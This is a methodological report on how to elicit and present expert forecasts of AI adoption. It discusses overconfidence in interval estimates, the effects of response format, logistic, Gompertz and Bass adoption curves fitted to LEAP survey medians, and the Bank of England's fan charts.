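In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the answer. Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside the ranges, when only about 20 should have. Many later experiments asked for 90% ranges on questions such as the length of the Nile, and Moore and Healy report in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that these ranges contain the correct answer less than half the time. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed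 to be, given how accurate people's information was.

Finance executives gave ranges that were too narrow even when forecasting stock market returns, which they follow for a living. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, collected more than 13,300 of these forecasts. The executives' 80% ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. In turbulent periods they lowered the bottom of their ranges, but not by enough, and the ranges contained the actual return least often. *Overconfident CFOs*, a McGraw Hill teaching note on the study, reports that on average the executives saw an 80% chance of the return landing within 14.5% of their forecast. Even if that means 14.5 points on each side, their ranges were 29 points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns spanned 42.2 points.

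Few studies compare experts with novices directly. One is *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), which gave 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, the same 40 questions. Half were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert in one half. On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and the novices' 41%. The experts' ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

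McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect about four misses in 40, but the participants missed about 24. When another 136 students guessed how the experts had done, they expected the experts' 90% ranges to contain the truth about 75% of the time. Officials who commission an AI survey may well also overestimate how often experts' ranges contain the truth. An AI researcher's median forecast could be better than an outsider's, but that is no reason to trust the width of the researcher's range.

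### Why people stop too soon

One explanation is that people judge the spread of possible outcomes from the few cases they can remember. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson (2007) built a model of this. Suppose an expert forecasting the spread of AI recalls how quickly four earlier technologies spread, and takes the slowest and the fastest as limits. If all five technologies are like random draws from one population, AI is equally likely to rank anywhere among them. It has a one-in-five chance of being the slowest and a one-in-five chance of being the fastest, so the range has only a 60% chance of containing it. With n remembered cases,

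chance that the range contains the outcome = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

The expert would need to recall 19 cases to reach 90%.

The model also explains why people do better when they judge a range that someone else has chosen. They can consider what share of the cases they remember falls inside it. If the range contains half of all cases, it will on average contain half of those they remember, so their estimate may be off but isn't biased toward overconfidence. In experiments, Juslin and colleagues found that people were much less overconfident when rating a given range than when producing their own.

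Another explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a best guess and don't move far enough from it. If so, stating the guess first should make ranges worse. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes three experiments in which 550 people gave their best judgment either before or after their range. The order made no difference to how well the ranges matched people's confidence. People may silently form a guess either way, so the result doesn't rule out anchoring, but it suggests that organizers gain little by asking for the best guess last.

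People may also give narrow ranges because narrow ranges are more useful. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a house sells for $525,000. Most buyers would prefer an estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 over one of $200,000 to $800,000, even though only the wider range contains the sale price. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, suggests that this habit is largely unconscious and that the small prizes in experiments aren't worth the effort of changing it. This explanation seems plausible for expert surveys, where a respondent who answers "between 2% and 70%" may worry about looking ignorant.

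### Quantities with no upper limit

Shares of work hours stop at 100%, but computing power, investment and the length of tasks that AI can complete have no upper limit. Students in McKenzie and colleagues' study, who were novices in technology, had particular trouble with large quantities. They made larger errors on the technology questions than the professionals did, but gave narrower ranges. The true values for the technology questions that asked for a quantity averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers made it hard for students to give wide enough ranges.

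Ranges for such quantities often need to be lopsided. Take the median forecast of $260 billion for private AI investment in 2030 that Murphy and colleagues collected. Suppose one expert with that median thinks there is a 10% chance that investment will be less than a quarter of this, and a 10% chance that it will be more than four times as much. The correct 80% range runs from $65 billion to $1,040 billion. An expert who thinks in dollars might instead notice that the lower limit is $195 billion below the median, and put the upper limit the same distance above it:

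| | Lower limit | Median | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances in dollars | $65 billion | $260 billion | $455 billion |
| Equal multiples | $65 billion | $260 billion | $1,040 billion |
| The equal-multiples range as base-10 logarithms of billions | 1.81 | 2.41 | 3.02 |

If the expert's beliefs follow a lognormal distribution, investment has about a 30% chance of exceeding $455 billion. The range in the first row therefore has a 60% chance of containing the outcome instead of 80%, even though its lower limit and median are right. The missing 20 percentage points are all in the upper tail, which planners most need to know about. McKenzie and colleagues describe an American manufacturer that sized a new factory using its marketing staff's range for future sales. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

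Units also affect which errors look large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts from 2022 with outcomes. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. The carbon capture error would hardly be visible on an ordinary graph that ran up to 10 million tonnes. Yet that forecast was 60 times the actual amount, while the hydrogen forecast was about half the actual cost.

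A linear slider creates the same problem before the expert answers. If a slider for METR's time horizon runs from zero to 1,000 hours, everything below ten hours fits into the first 1% of the line, even though going from three hours to ten more than triples the horizon. The top half of the line covers a single doubling. On a logarithmic slider from one hour to 1,000, each tenfold increase gets a third of the line, and an expert can mark three hours as precisely as ten.

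Organizers can keep ordinary units for shares, because doubling 60% gives an impossible answer.

### How the response scale moves answers

Even a plain line can affect the answers people mark on it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes asking specialists in oesophageal cancer for thousands of probabilities. They marked several answers on one line, labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space the marks so they looked neat. Other formats were also difficult to use. The specialists struggled to picture a hundred patients with a rare cancer and the same exact characteristics, and comparing every probability with a lottery took too long.

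LEAP's experts can drag their quantiles along a chart, which might also tempt them to space the quantiles evenly. The panel's 9%, 18% and 28% for work hours in 2030 are almost evenly spaced, but the upper gap is wider in its 5%, 8% and 14% for 2027, as one would expect for a growing share. If the chart does encourage even spacing, it does not do so consistently. LEAP could check by comparing experts who drag the points with those who type their answers, but experts choose their own method, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

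The ends of a scale also affect answers, because people take the middle to be normal. In a German study from 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours". Forecasters could be even more influenced by the scale, because they know less about the answer than these people knew about their own behavior.

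Bouchard criticized LEAP's slowest scenario for 2030, which includes household robots, out of the same concern. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus, who tend to be optimistic about AI, did not expect such robots until mid-2032.

People can also confuse units. McKenzie and colleagues discarded 240 of their 5,400 ranges, and in 215 of those the person had given a quantity when the question asked for a percentage, or the reverse. The unit should therefore appear beside the answer box as well as in the question.

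### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of a response format on forecasts about AI concerns very small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its tournament describes a survey of 912 college graduates, who gave the chance of various disasters by 2100 as percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples, among them a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn will become US president (1 in 10 million). Their median answers changed enormously:

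| Event before 2100 | As a percentage | As odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Nobody can hold both beliefs, and the result doesn't show which is closer to what people think. Someone typing a percentage may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer above zero, but the examples gave people very small numbers to start from. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, it can't tell how much each contributed. A follow-up could show some people the same examples as percentages, with lightning at about 0.0003%, and ask others for odds with only everyday examples such as dice.

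The effect may be smaller among specialists, many of whom had views about these risks before anyone surveyed them. But even if asking for odds lowered their answers only a thousandfold, a 3% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000.

One of LEAP's authors, replying to Bouchard, described the result as a problem with measuring low probabilities, distinct from ordinary wording effects. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask about levels through quartiles, which don't require anyone to estimate a tiny probability. For rare outcomes, Avital Morris, in a post written with the institute, suggests asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning. Morris explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them.

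### What widens the ranges

The easiest remedy is to ask for each limit separately. Soll and Klayman asked some people for a single 80% range, and others for one value they were 90% sure the truth was above and another they were 90% sure it was below. The two requests are logically equivalent, but according to Mandelkern's essay, the single ranges contained the truth 39% of the time and the separate limits 57%. Thinking about each limit separately may bring different evidence to mind. For AI investment, an expert might think of a market crash when setting the lower limit and of government spending when setting the upper one.

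Organizers can also divide the whole range of possible values into bins and ask experts for the probability of each, a method Uriel Haran developed called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). The analyst then calculates a range from the answers. Haran found that this reduced overprecision and sometimes eliminated it, probably because people have to consider values they would otherwise ignore. For METR's time horizon, each bin could cover one doubling, such as 6 to 12 hours and 12 to 24, with an open-ended bin at the top. If many experts put a lot of probability in the top bin, the organizers have stopped the scale too early.

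People spread probability too evenly among bins, so adding bins at the extremes or making every bin wider can widen the distribution even if people's views of the outcome haven't changed. Bins also give a less stable measure of skill than quantiles do. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, people's accuracy in the first survey correlated with their accuracy in the last at 0.58 when they gave quantiles, but only 0.26 when they used bins.

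With the IDEA protocol's four-step question, experts produce a range and then, in the last step, judge it by rating their confidence in its limits. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the question on epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists. After the analysts adjusted the ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still too low. The finance executives' figure was much lower, at 36%, but the questions were too different for a fair comparison.

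A survey form could add a similar check to any method. After an expert gives 10% and 90% quantiles, the form can show them as a range and ask how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. An expert who answers 60% has given a range that is too narrow by their own judgment, and can widen it until their answer is 80%.

Training helps, but people's ranges remain too narrow. After Alpert and Raiffa showed people their results and explained the problem at length, the share of true values outside their 98% ranges fell from 34% to 19%, still far above the correct 2%. McKenzie and colleagues cite a study in which auditors' 98% ranges for account balances contained the true value 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training and a chance to revise their answers, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

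Forecasters learn slowly from feedback on their real forecasts. Benefits Canada reports on a later study of finance executives by Ben-David, Graham, Harvey and two colleagues. Executives whose range missed the outcome widened their next range by about 7.5 percentage points, but they needed to widen it by another 23.1 points. Even those who had been forecasting the longest never widened their ranges enough.

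Analysts could instead widen the ranges themselves. If an expert's range for AI investment is $130 billion to $520 billion, with a median of $260 billion, making it 2.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale gives $46 billion to about $1.5 trillion. Stretching the range in dollars would put the lower limit below zero. The factor of 2.5 comes from Soll and Klayman's worst cases, and the right factor depends on the people and the question. Analysts who apply a correction should also publish the original ranges.

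Few of these remedies have been tried on AI indicators. LEAP asks for separate quantiles, which resembles Soll and Klayman's approach, but it doesn't ask anyone for a single range, so how much this helps is unknown. One of its authors says the panel is also testing how framing and response format affect answers. The evidence for SPIES, the four-step question and training comes from other subjects, most of which change far more slowly than AI.

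## Drawing adoption curves from expert judgment

LEAP's experts forecast the share of work hours assisted by AI at three dates, the last in 2030. An agency planning for 2040 has to extend those forecasts, but a constant growth rate would eventually take the share past 100%. Analysts therefore often fit an adoption curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling, the highest level the indicator can reach.

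### Why growth speeds up and then slows

A new technology spreads slowly at first because few people have seen anyone use it. As more people use it, more of their friends and colleagues see what it can do, and growth speeds up. Growth slows once most of the people who would benefit already use it, because the rest have less need of it or stronger objections. The same slow-fast-slow pattern can appear without any copying. If a product steadily improves, and most people have middling standards for how good it must be before they use it, few will start early, many in the middle and few at the end.

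The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic:

X(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here X(t) is the level at time t, K is the ceiling, m is the date when the level reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the speed. While the level is low, it multiplies by about e^r each year, so an r of 0.33 means growth of roughly 39% a year. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of r.

A logistic curve slows down as a mirror image of its start. A Gompertz curve approaches its ceiling more gradually:

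X(t) = K × e^(−e^(−c(t − m)))

In this formula, m is the date when the level rises fastest, which happens at 37% of the ceiling. The constant c determines the proportion by which the percentage growth rate shrinks each year. With a c of 0.13, each year's growth rate is about 12% lower than the last.

Frank Bass, a marketing researcher, designed his model for first purchases of new products:

X(t) = K × (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

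Time now runs from the product's launch. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which eventual buyers adopt without influence from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as others adopt. If p is 1% and q is 40%, the rate starts at 1% a year and reaches 21% when half of the eventual buyers have adopted. The model counts people who have adopted at least once, so its curve cannot fall. It therefore suits "has ever used AI" better than a share of work hours.

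### Parameters, levels or a past technology

Organizers can ask experts for a curve's parameters, for its level at several dates, or for a past technology that it should resemble.

Experts can judge some parameters much better than others. The ceiling is concrete, because an expert can think about which workers will never need AI. Asking when adoption will reach half the ceiling is an ordinary date question. But few people have an intuition for a coefficient of imitation, and r is a growth rate, which people have trouble compounding. Organizers could take the coefficient from past products instead. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing notes, puts its average between 0.38 and 0.53. With p at 1%, growth would peak about nine years after launch if the coefficient is 0.38 and about seven years after launch if it is 0.53.

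When organizers ask experts for adoption levels on set dates, as LEAP does, the experts don't have to work with formulas, and the organizers can score their answers. The analyst still has to choose a formula for the curve, and the dates have to run late enough to show adoption slowing down.

A past technology can supply a whole adoption curve, but experts can disagree about which one to use. Murphy and colleagues quote respondents who used comparisons to forecast daily use of AI companions. One chose Facebook, which by that person's figures about half of US adults used daily in 2021. Another reasoned that about a quarter of adults go to therapy and that AI companionship would level off there. The Facebook comparison therefore gives a ceiling about twice as high as the therapy comparison. An expert who names a past technology should also say whether AI will share its ceiling, its speed or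 both, and which event counts as the launch.

For AI indicators, it is probably best to ask experts for levels and the ceiling, and to check the resulting curves against past technologies. This recommendation is based on a judgment about what experts can reason about, because there is little evidence on which method gives the most accurate curves.

### What the work-hours forecasts leave open

To fit a logistic curve to LEAP's median work-hours forecasts of 4%, 8% and 18%, an analyst can choose a ceiling K and calculate ln(X/(K − X)) for each forecast. On a perfect logistic curve these values would lie on a straight line. With a ceiling of 100% they are −3.18, −2.44 and −1.52, and the best line through them rises by 0.33 a year, which is r. Repeating this with lower ceilings, and with a Gompertz curve, gives:

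| | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP medians | 4% | 8% | 18% | not asked | not asked |
| Logistic, 100% ceiling | 4.1% | 7.7% | 18.3% | 54% | 86% |
| Logistic, 40% ceiling | 4.0% | 7.9% | 18.0% | 34% | 39% |
| Logistic, 25% ceiling | 3.8% | 8.5% | 17.8% | 24% | 25% |
| Gompertz, 100% ceiling | 4.0% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 40% | 61% |

All four curves stay within half a percentage point of the forecasts, and most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the slightly better fit of the logistic curve with a 40% ceiling is no reason to prefer it to the one with a 100% ceiling. By 2040 the curves are up to 61 percentage points apart. Even a logistic and a Gompertz curve with the same ceiling differ by 25 points.

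New measurements don't show which ceiling is right either, because all four curves put the share at about 4.8% in mid-2026. The survey found 6.3% then, so the curves start too low, perhaps because LEAP's respondents saw an outdated baseline.

A forecast for a later date helps much more. LEAP did ask about AI companions in 2040, and the median expert expected 10% of US adults to use them daily in 2027, 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. The ceiling is about 35% for a logistic curve through these three points and about 42% for a Gompertz curve. The three forecasts are medians from the whole panel, so there may be few experts who hold exactly that view.

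### Fitting a curve too early

Waiting for more data is a slow remedy. Analysts who use the Bass model often estimate the ceiling from the data. Van Den Bulte and Lilien (1997) found in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* that this estimate is often close to the number of people who have already adopted, so the curve levels off just beyond the last data point.

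When adoption curves for twelve innovations were refitted with later data added step by step, each 10% rise in the number of adopters came with a rise of roughly 5% in the estimated ceiling and a fall of about 10% in the coefficient of imitation. The predicted end of growth kept moving further away. In simulations, where the true curve was known, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and the coefficient of imitation 30% too high. The bias was worse with noisy data, few data points and a last observation far below the true ceiling, all of which currently apply to AI adoption at work.

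When Van Den Bulte and Lilien made the model more flexible by adding parameters, its estimates for six innovations drifted more. Analysts also can't fix the problem by raising every estimated ceiling by a fixed amount. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* reports that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction, depending on whether the curve is lopsided toward early or late adoption.

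Curves that experts draw by judgment have been tested less. In an early test, LEAP's medians were below the measured share by mid-2026, but the baseline error makes it hard to tell how much of the gap came from poor judgment. The gap also gives no evidence about whether experts can estimate the ceiling on adoption.

### Asking for the ceiling

Organizers cannot get the ceiling from the data, so they have to ask each expert to estimate it and say how uncertain the estimate is. They also need to define the ceiling, since new AI systems could keep raising it. One definition would be the highest share of work hours that the survey will report in any year up to 2050.

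The ceiling is easier to judge when split into two parts, the share of workers who use AI each week and the share of their hours in which they use it. In mid-2026, according to the FRED Blog, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Since 6.3% of all work hours were assisted, those users had help for about 16% of their hours, assuming that they work as long as everyone else. An expert can estimate how far each share will rise. The ceiling is 40% if 80% of workers eventually use AI every week for half of their hours, and 15% if 60% use it for a quarter of their hours.

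Some LEAP respondents argued for a natural ceiling on adoption, saying that clerks, bartenders and plumbers don't need generative AI. Another cited research suggesting that AI could speed up around half of all tasks. The St. Louis Fed researchers have compared judgments like these with workers' actual use of AI. "Exposure" scores, which rate how much AI could help in each job, explain at most about half of the variation in use between occupations. The scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about double the prediction.

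Medical secretaries may still reach the level predicted for them if privacy rules or software change. But the laundry workers have already passed theirs, so a ceiling based on a list of unsuitable jobs can easily be too low.

Suppose an expert gives 25%, 40% and 70% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for the ceiling on work hours. Logistic curves that have those ceilings and fit LEAP's three medians reach 25%, 39% and 64% in 2040. The expert's 50% range for that year therefore runs from 25% to 64%, before allowing for uncertainty about the level in 2030. Organizers can also ask for the 2040 level directly and show the expert any conflict. A forecast for 2040 is easier to score than one for the ceiling, because nobody can be sure that an indicator has reached its ceiling until long after growth stops.

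Adoption may not follow an S-shaped curve. Assisted hours could peak and then decline if AI replaces the workers it once helped. An expert who thinks this is likely should give levels for several dates instead of a ceiling.

### Several curves for one technology

The ceiling and speed of an adoption curve depend on what counts as adoption. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that 61.8% of US adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for some purpose in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds that nearly 90% of people who use these tools do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day.

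At work, the more demanding measures start lower and grow proportionally faster. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* has figures for US employees in August 2026, and Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, gives the same measures for August 2025. The last column of this table extends each measure along a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, and the last row uses Bick and colleagues' series for generative AI:

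| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Date of reaching 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | Already passed |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | Spring 2028 |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | Autumn 2029 |
| Share of work hours assisted | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (mid-2026) | 2035 |

Two readings are a weak basis for a curve, and a 100% ceiling is surely too high for hours. But the same assumption gives dates about nine years apart, so an expert asked only about "AI adoption at work" could be forecasting any of these curves.

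Widespread use of AI also doesn't guarantee that it assists many work hours. In the Fed researchers' data, 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use AI for their jobs. Yet in computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, AI assisted only 15.1% of work hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick and colleagues. That share had fallen from 11.9% to 9.7% during 2025, so an analyst who fitted a curve at the end of that year might have concluded that growth was over.

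Surveys of apparently the same thing also disagree. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a Federal Reserve household survey from October 2025 found one in four workers using generative AI on the job. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives 40.7% for the last quarter of 2025. One of the three surveys that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows shows use at work falling. An analyst who combined an early point from one survey with a later point from another could find growth or a decline that never happened.

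### Driverless ride-hailing

LEAP also asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide. According to Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the results, the median expert expected the share to rise from 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024 to 20% by the end of 2030. The median forecast was 12% among the public and 8% among superforecasters.

To reach 20%, the share has to double about once a year for six years. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it will be at 92% by the end of 2035. If the ceiling is 40%, growth will be fastest at the end of 2030, and the share will reach only 39% by the end of 2035. A city deciding how many taxi licenses to issue for the 2030s would need to know which ceiling the experts had in mind.

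On a steep curve, even a gap as wide as 20% versus 8% amounts to only a short delay. On a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, the superforecasters' share would reach 20% late in 2032, less than two years after the experts'. If both groups gave dates as well as levels, readers could see whether they disagree about how widely driverless cars will eventually be used.

The imitation described by the Bass model probably matters less for driverless cars. A passenger can't choose one until a company has built it and a regulator has allowed it on the road, so supply may limit growth more than customers' hesitation does. Organizers could ask experts what share of the country's trips will start in places with a driverless service, and what share of those trips will use it. If the answers are 50% and 40%, the national share is 20%. Experts would account for snow, rural roads and local bans in the first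 answer, and for prices and waiting times in the second.

### Will AI spread at the pace of past technologies?

In *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, Wagener (2025) calls generative AI the most rapidly adopted general purpose technology in history and argues that each such technology has spread faster than the one before. About three in five US adults had used generative AI within three years of its release. Wagener wrote the report for a technology trade association, but academic surveys also show rapid early adoption. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that nearly 40% of working-age adults were using generative AI less than two years after its introduction, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years.

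LEAP respondents who expected rapid growth to continue pointed out that companies are adding AI to email, calendars and office software that people already use, so workers don't have to look for it. Use also seems to grow with experience. The Fed researchers found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

Other respondents thought history was still a good guide. One recalled that the integrated circuit took about 15 years to change electronics and that computers took about 25 years to have their effect. Another noted that driverless cars had taken more than 15 years of research and over $100 billion, and companies were still scaling them up. Organizations have to redesign how they work before they can use a new tool for much of the day, and several respondents doubted that most could make those changes quickly.

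Company executives don't all expect rapid growth either. In the Stanford lab's figures from seven countries, collected between May and July 2026, firms in most countries expected to use less generative AI but more of other kinds of AI. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years.

The case that AI is spreading unusually fast is strongest for people trying it. A chatbot can be free and runs on a phone people already own, while the first users of personal computers had to buy an expensive machine. The case is weaker for use at work. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that overall adoption had been faster than for either personal computers or the internet, but adoption at work had only kept pace with the personal computer.

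LEAP's work-hours forecasts imply fairly fast adoption by historical standards. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives an average of 16 years from launch to peak sales in developed countries. At that pace, sales of a product launched in late 2022, as ChatGPT was, would peak around 2038. The logistic curves fitted to LEAP's medians grow fastest in mid-2031 with a 40% ceiling and in mid-2035 with a 100% ceiling. The comparison is loose because sales and work hours are different measures, but it shows that an expert can expect AI to spread faster than most past products and still expect it to assist less than half of all work hours in 2040.

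## Fan charts for eliciting and showing uncertainty over time

An adoption curve through LEAP's medians leaves out the 25% and 75% quantiles that the experts also gave for every date. A fan chart shows all three, with a central line for the forecast and shaded bands for the range of likely values at each date. The bands usually widen with time, which gives the chart its name.

### From quantiles to a fan

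Suppose one expert's answers about the share of US work hours assisted by AI match LEAP's medians:

| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% quantile | 6% | 14% | 28% |
| Median | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 25% quantile | 2.5% | 5% | 9% |

The analyst plots the nine values, joins those in the same row with lines, and shades the area between the top and bottom lines. The shading directly above a date shows the range for that date. At the end of 2030, it runs from 9% to 28%. The value is as likely to fall outside the band as inside it.

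A paler 90% band needs the 5% and 95% quantiles. If nobody asked the expert for them, the analyst must get them from a fitted curve, whose tails depend heavily on the choice of formula. The analyst also fills in the values between the three dates the expert was asked about. For 2028, a straight line gives a median of 11.3%, while growth at a constant percentage rate gives 10.5%. Dots at the three dates would show readers which values came from the expert.

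### The Bank of England's method

The Bank of England published its first inflation fan chart in February 1996. Its earlier charts had a central line and a shaded area, which extended on each side of the line by the average size of the previous ten years' forecast errors. Britton, Fisher and Whitley (1998), in *The Inflation Report projections*, explain that inflation should normally have landed in the shaded area just over half the time. But readers often took the edges of the area for the highest and lowest possible values, and they gave too much weight to small changes in the central line.

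The fan chart relied more on judgment. For each forecast, the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, settled three things with the help of the Bank's staff:

1. The central value was the mode, the single most likely outcome.
2. For the spread, they started from the variance of the previous ten years' errors and adjusted it if the future looked more or less uncertain than the past.
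3. The skew was the distance between the mean and the mode. For each lopsided risk, the staff put an alternative assumption into a model of the economy and multiplied its effect on inflation by a probability weight from the committee. They then added up the results.

One lopsided risk arose in 1997, when several building societies (lenders owned by their members) became banks and gave their members windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above this amount than below it. If, for example, a spending spree would have added two percentage points to inflation and the committee had given it a weight of 20%, the mean would have been 0.4 points above the mode.

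These three numbers determine a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another. In slightly simpler notation than the Bank's, its density is

f(x) = 2 / ((s₁ + s₂)√(2π)) × e^(−(x − m)² / (2s²))

where m is the mode, and s equals s₁ below the mode and s₂ above it. The skew is

mean − mode = √(2/π) × (s₂ − s₁).

If the mode is 2.5%, s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 1.5, the mean is 2.9% and the median is 2.8%. Inflation then has a 60% chance of exceeding the "central" forecast of 2.5%.

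To draw the bands, the staff started at the mode and moved outward in both directions, keeping the density equal at the two edges, until the band held 10% of the probability. They colored this band the deepest red. Eight pairs of paler bands, each pair covering another 10%, extended the fan to 90%. In the example, the deepest band runs from 2.4% to 2.7%, so it contains neither the mean nor the median. The whole fan runs from 0.9% to 5.0%, with a 4% chance of inflation below it and a 6% chance above.

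A fan built from quantiles would leave 5% of the probability on each side. *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (Wallis, 1999) proposed this kind of fan because it better reflected how far the risks lay above the inflation target. It also suits expert surveys, since most people can name a value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, but few can find two points of equal density.

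The Bank's procedure was a form of expert elicitation. About a month before publication, the committee discussed its assumptions and the risks without seeing a forecast. At a second meeting it reviewed a draft fan, and at a third it made final adjustments. If the fan did not match the members' views, the staff changed the assumptions or the weights. They worked out the spread and skew for only two dates, one and two years ahead, and interpolated the rest.

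### How the fans performed, and Bernanke's advice

Checking the coverage of a fan chart takes years. In *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005) had only 22 two-year-ahead inflation fans to compare with outcomes. The Bank of England had published them quarterly, so neighboring forecasts covered mostly the same events, and the 22 provided much less evidence than 22 forecasts for non-overlapping periods would have.

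The early fans were much too wide, probably because their spread was initially based on forecast errors from a more volatile decade. Inflation then rose sharply in the 2020s. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Deputy Governor Ramsden as saying in November 2022 that the Bank was using a "historically large skew" to quantify the risk of higher inflation.

Later evaluations were fairly favorable. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. A statistical method that estimates quantiles from economic data did better in some respects, especially in the tails. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite large recent errors.

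By then Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had advised the Bank to drop the charts. He wrote in his 2024 review that they had weak conceptual foundations, received little public attention and conveyed little that the Bank could not communicate more directly. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios alongside its central forecast.

*The Bernanke Review*, by Aikman and Barwell, collects replies from economists who follow the Bank. Kate Barker thought fan charts had probably outlived their time, but that scenarios would be less adaptable for conveying uncertainty about how known shocks feed through. Charles Goodhart objected that so many scenarios are possible that choosing among them is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan. Aikman pointed out that people can check over the years whether outcomes match a fan's bands, but have no clear way to do this for scenarios.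 Aikman's objection matters most for expert surveys, because organizers want to find out whose forecasts were good.

The Bank of England (2024) promised action on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, but it hasn't abandoned fan charts. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) wrote that the Bank would keep them "for now", base them on past errors, and describe the balance of risks in words. Reuters (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Bank published three scenarios instead of a single forecast because of the Iran war.

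The Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has two scenarios and a central projection with fans. The shading covers 30%, 60% and 90% of the probability. Staff set the fans' width from forecast errors since 2004, excluding the pandemic, and the committee no longer uses skew to express its judgment of the risks. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% in one scenario and 3.6% in the other, so the first scenario is almost four times as far from the center as the second. The report gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so a reader can't turn that difference into a skew.

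Another weakness of a fan based on past errors is that the past may have been calmer. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) based its March 2023 inflation fan on errors since 2003. The OBR's *Presenting uncertainty in our forecasts* notes that the country was then going through its largest inflation shock since the 1980s. Millard, in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found problems with the fans of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research but still considered past errors a useful basis. Few AI indicators have a long enough record of forecasts to use this method. LEAP began only in 2025, so for now the width of an AI fan has to come mostly from judgment.

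### What the bands leave out

A fan chart gives a range for each date separately. In the work-hours example, the share has a 25% chance of being above the band at the end of 2025, and the same chance in 2027 and in 2030. Its chance of being above the band at all three dates is also 25% if a share that starts above the band always stays there, but only 1.6% if the outcomes at the three dates are independent. The true chance is probably in between, so a path along the top of the fan from start to finish is less likely than it looks from the shading.

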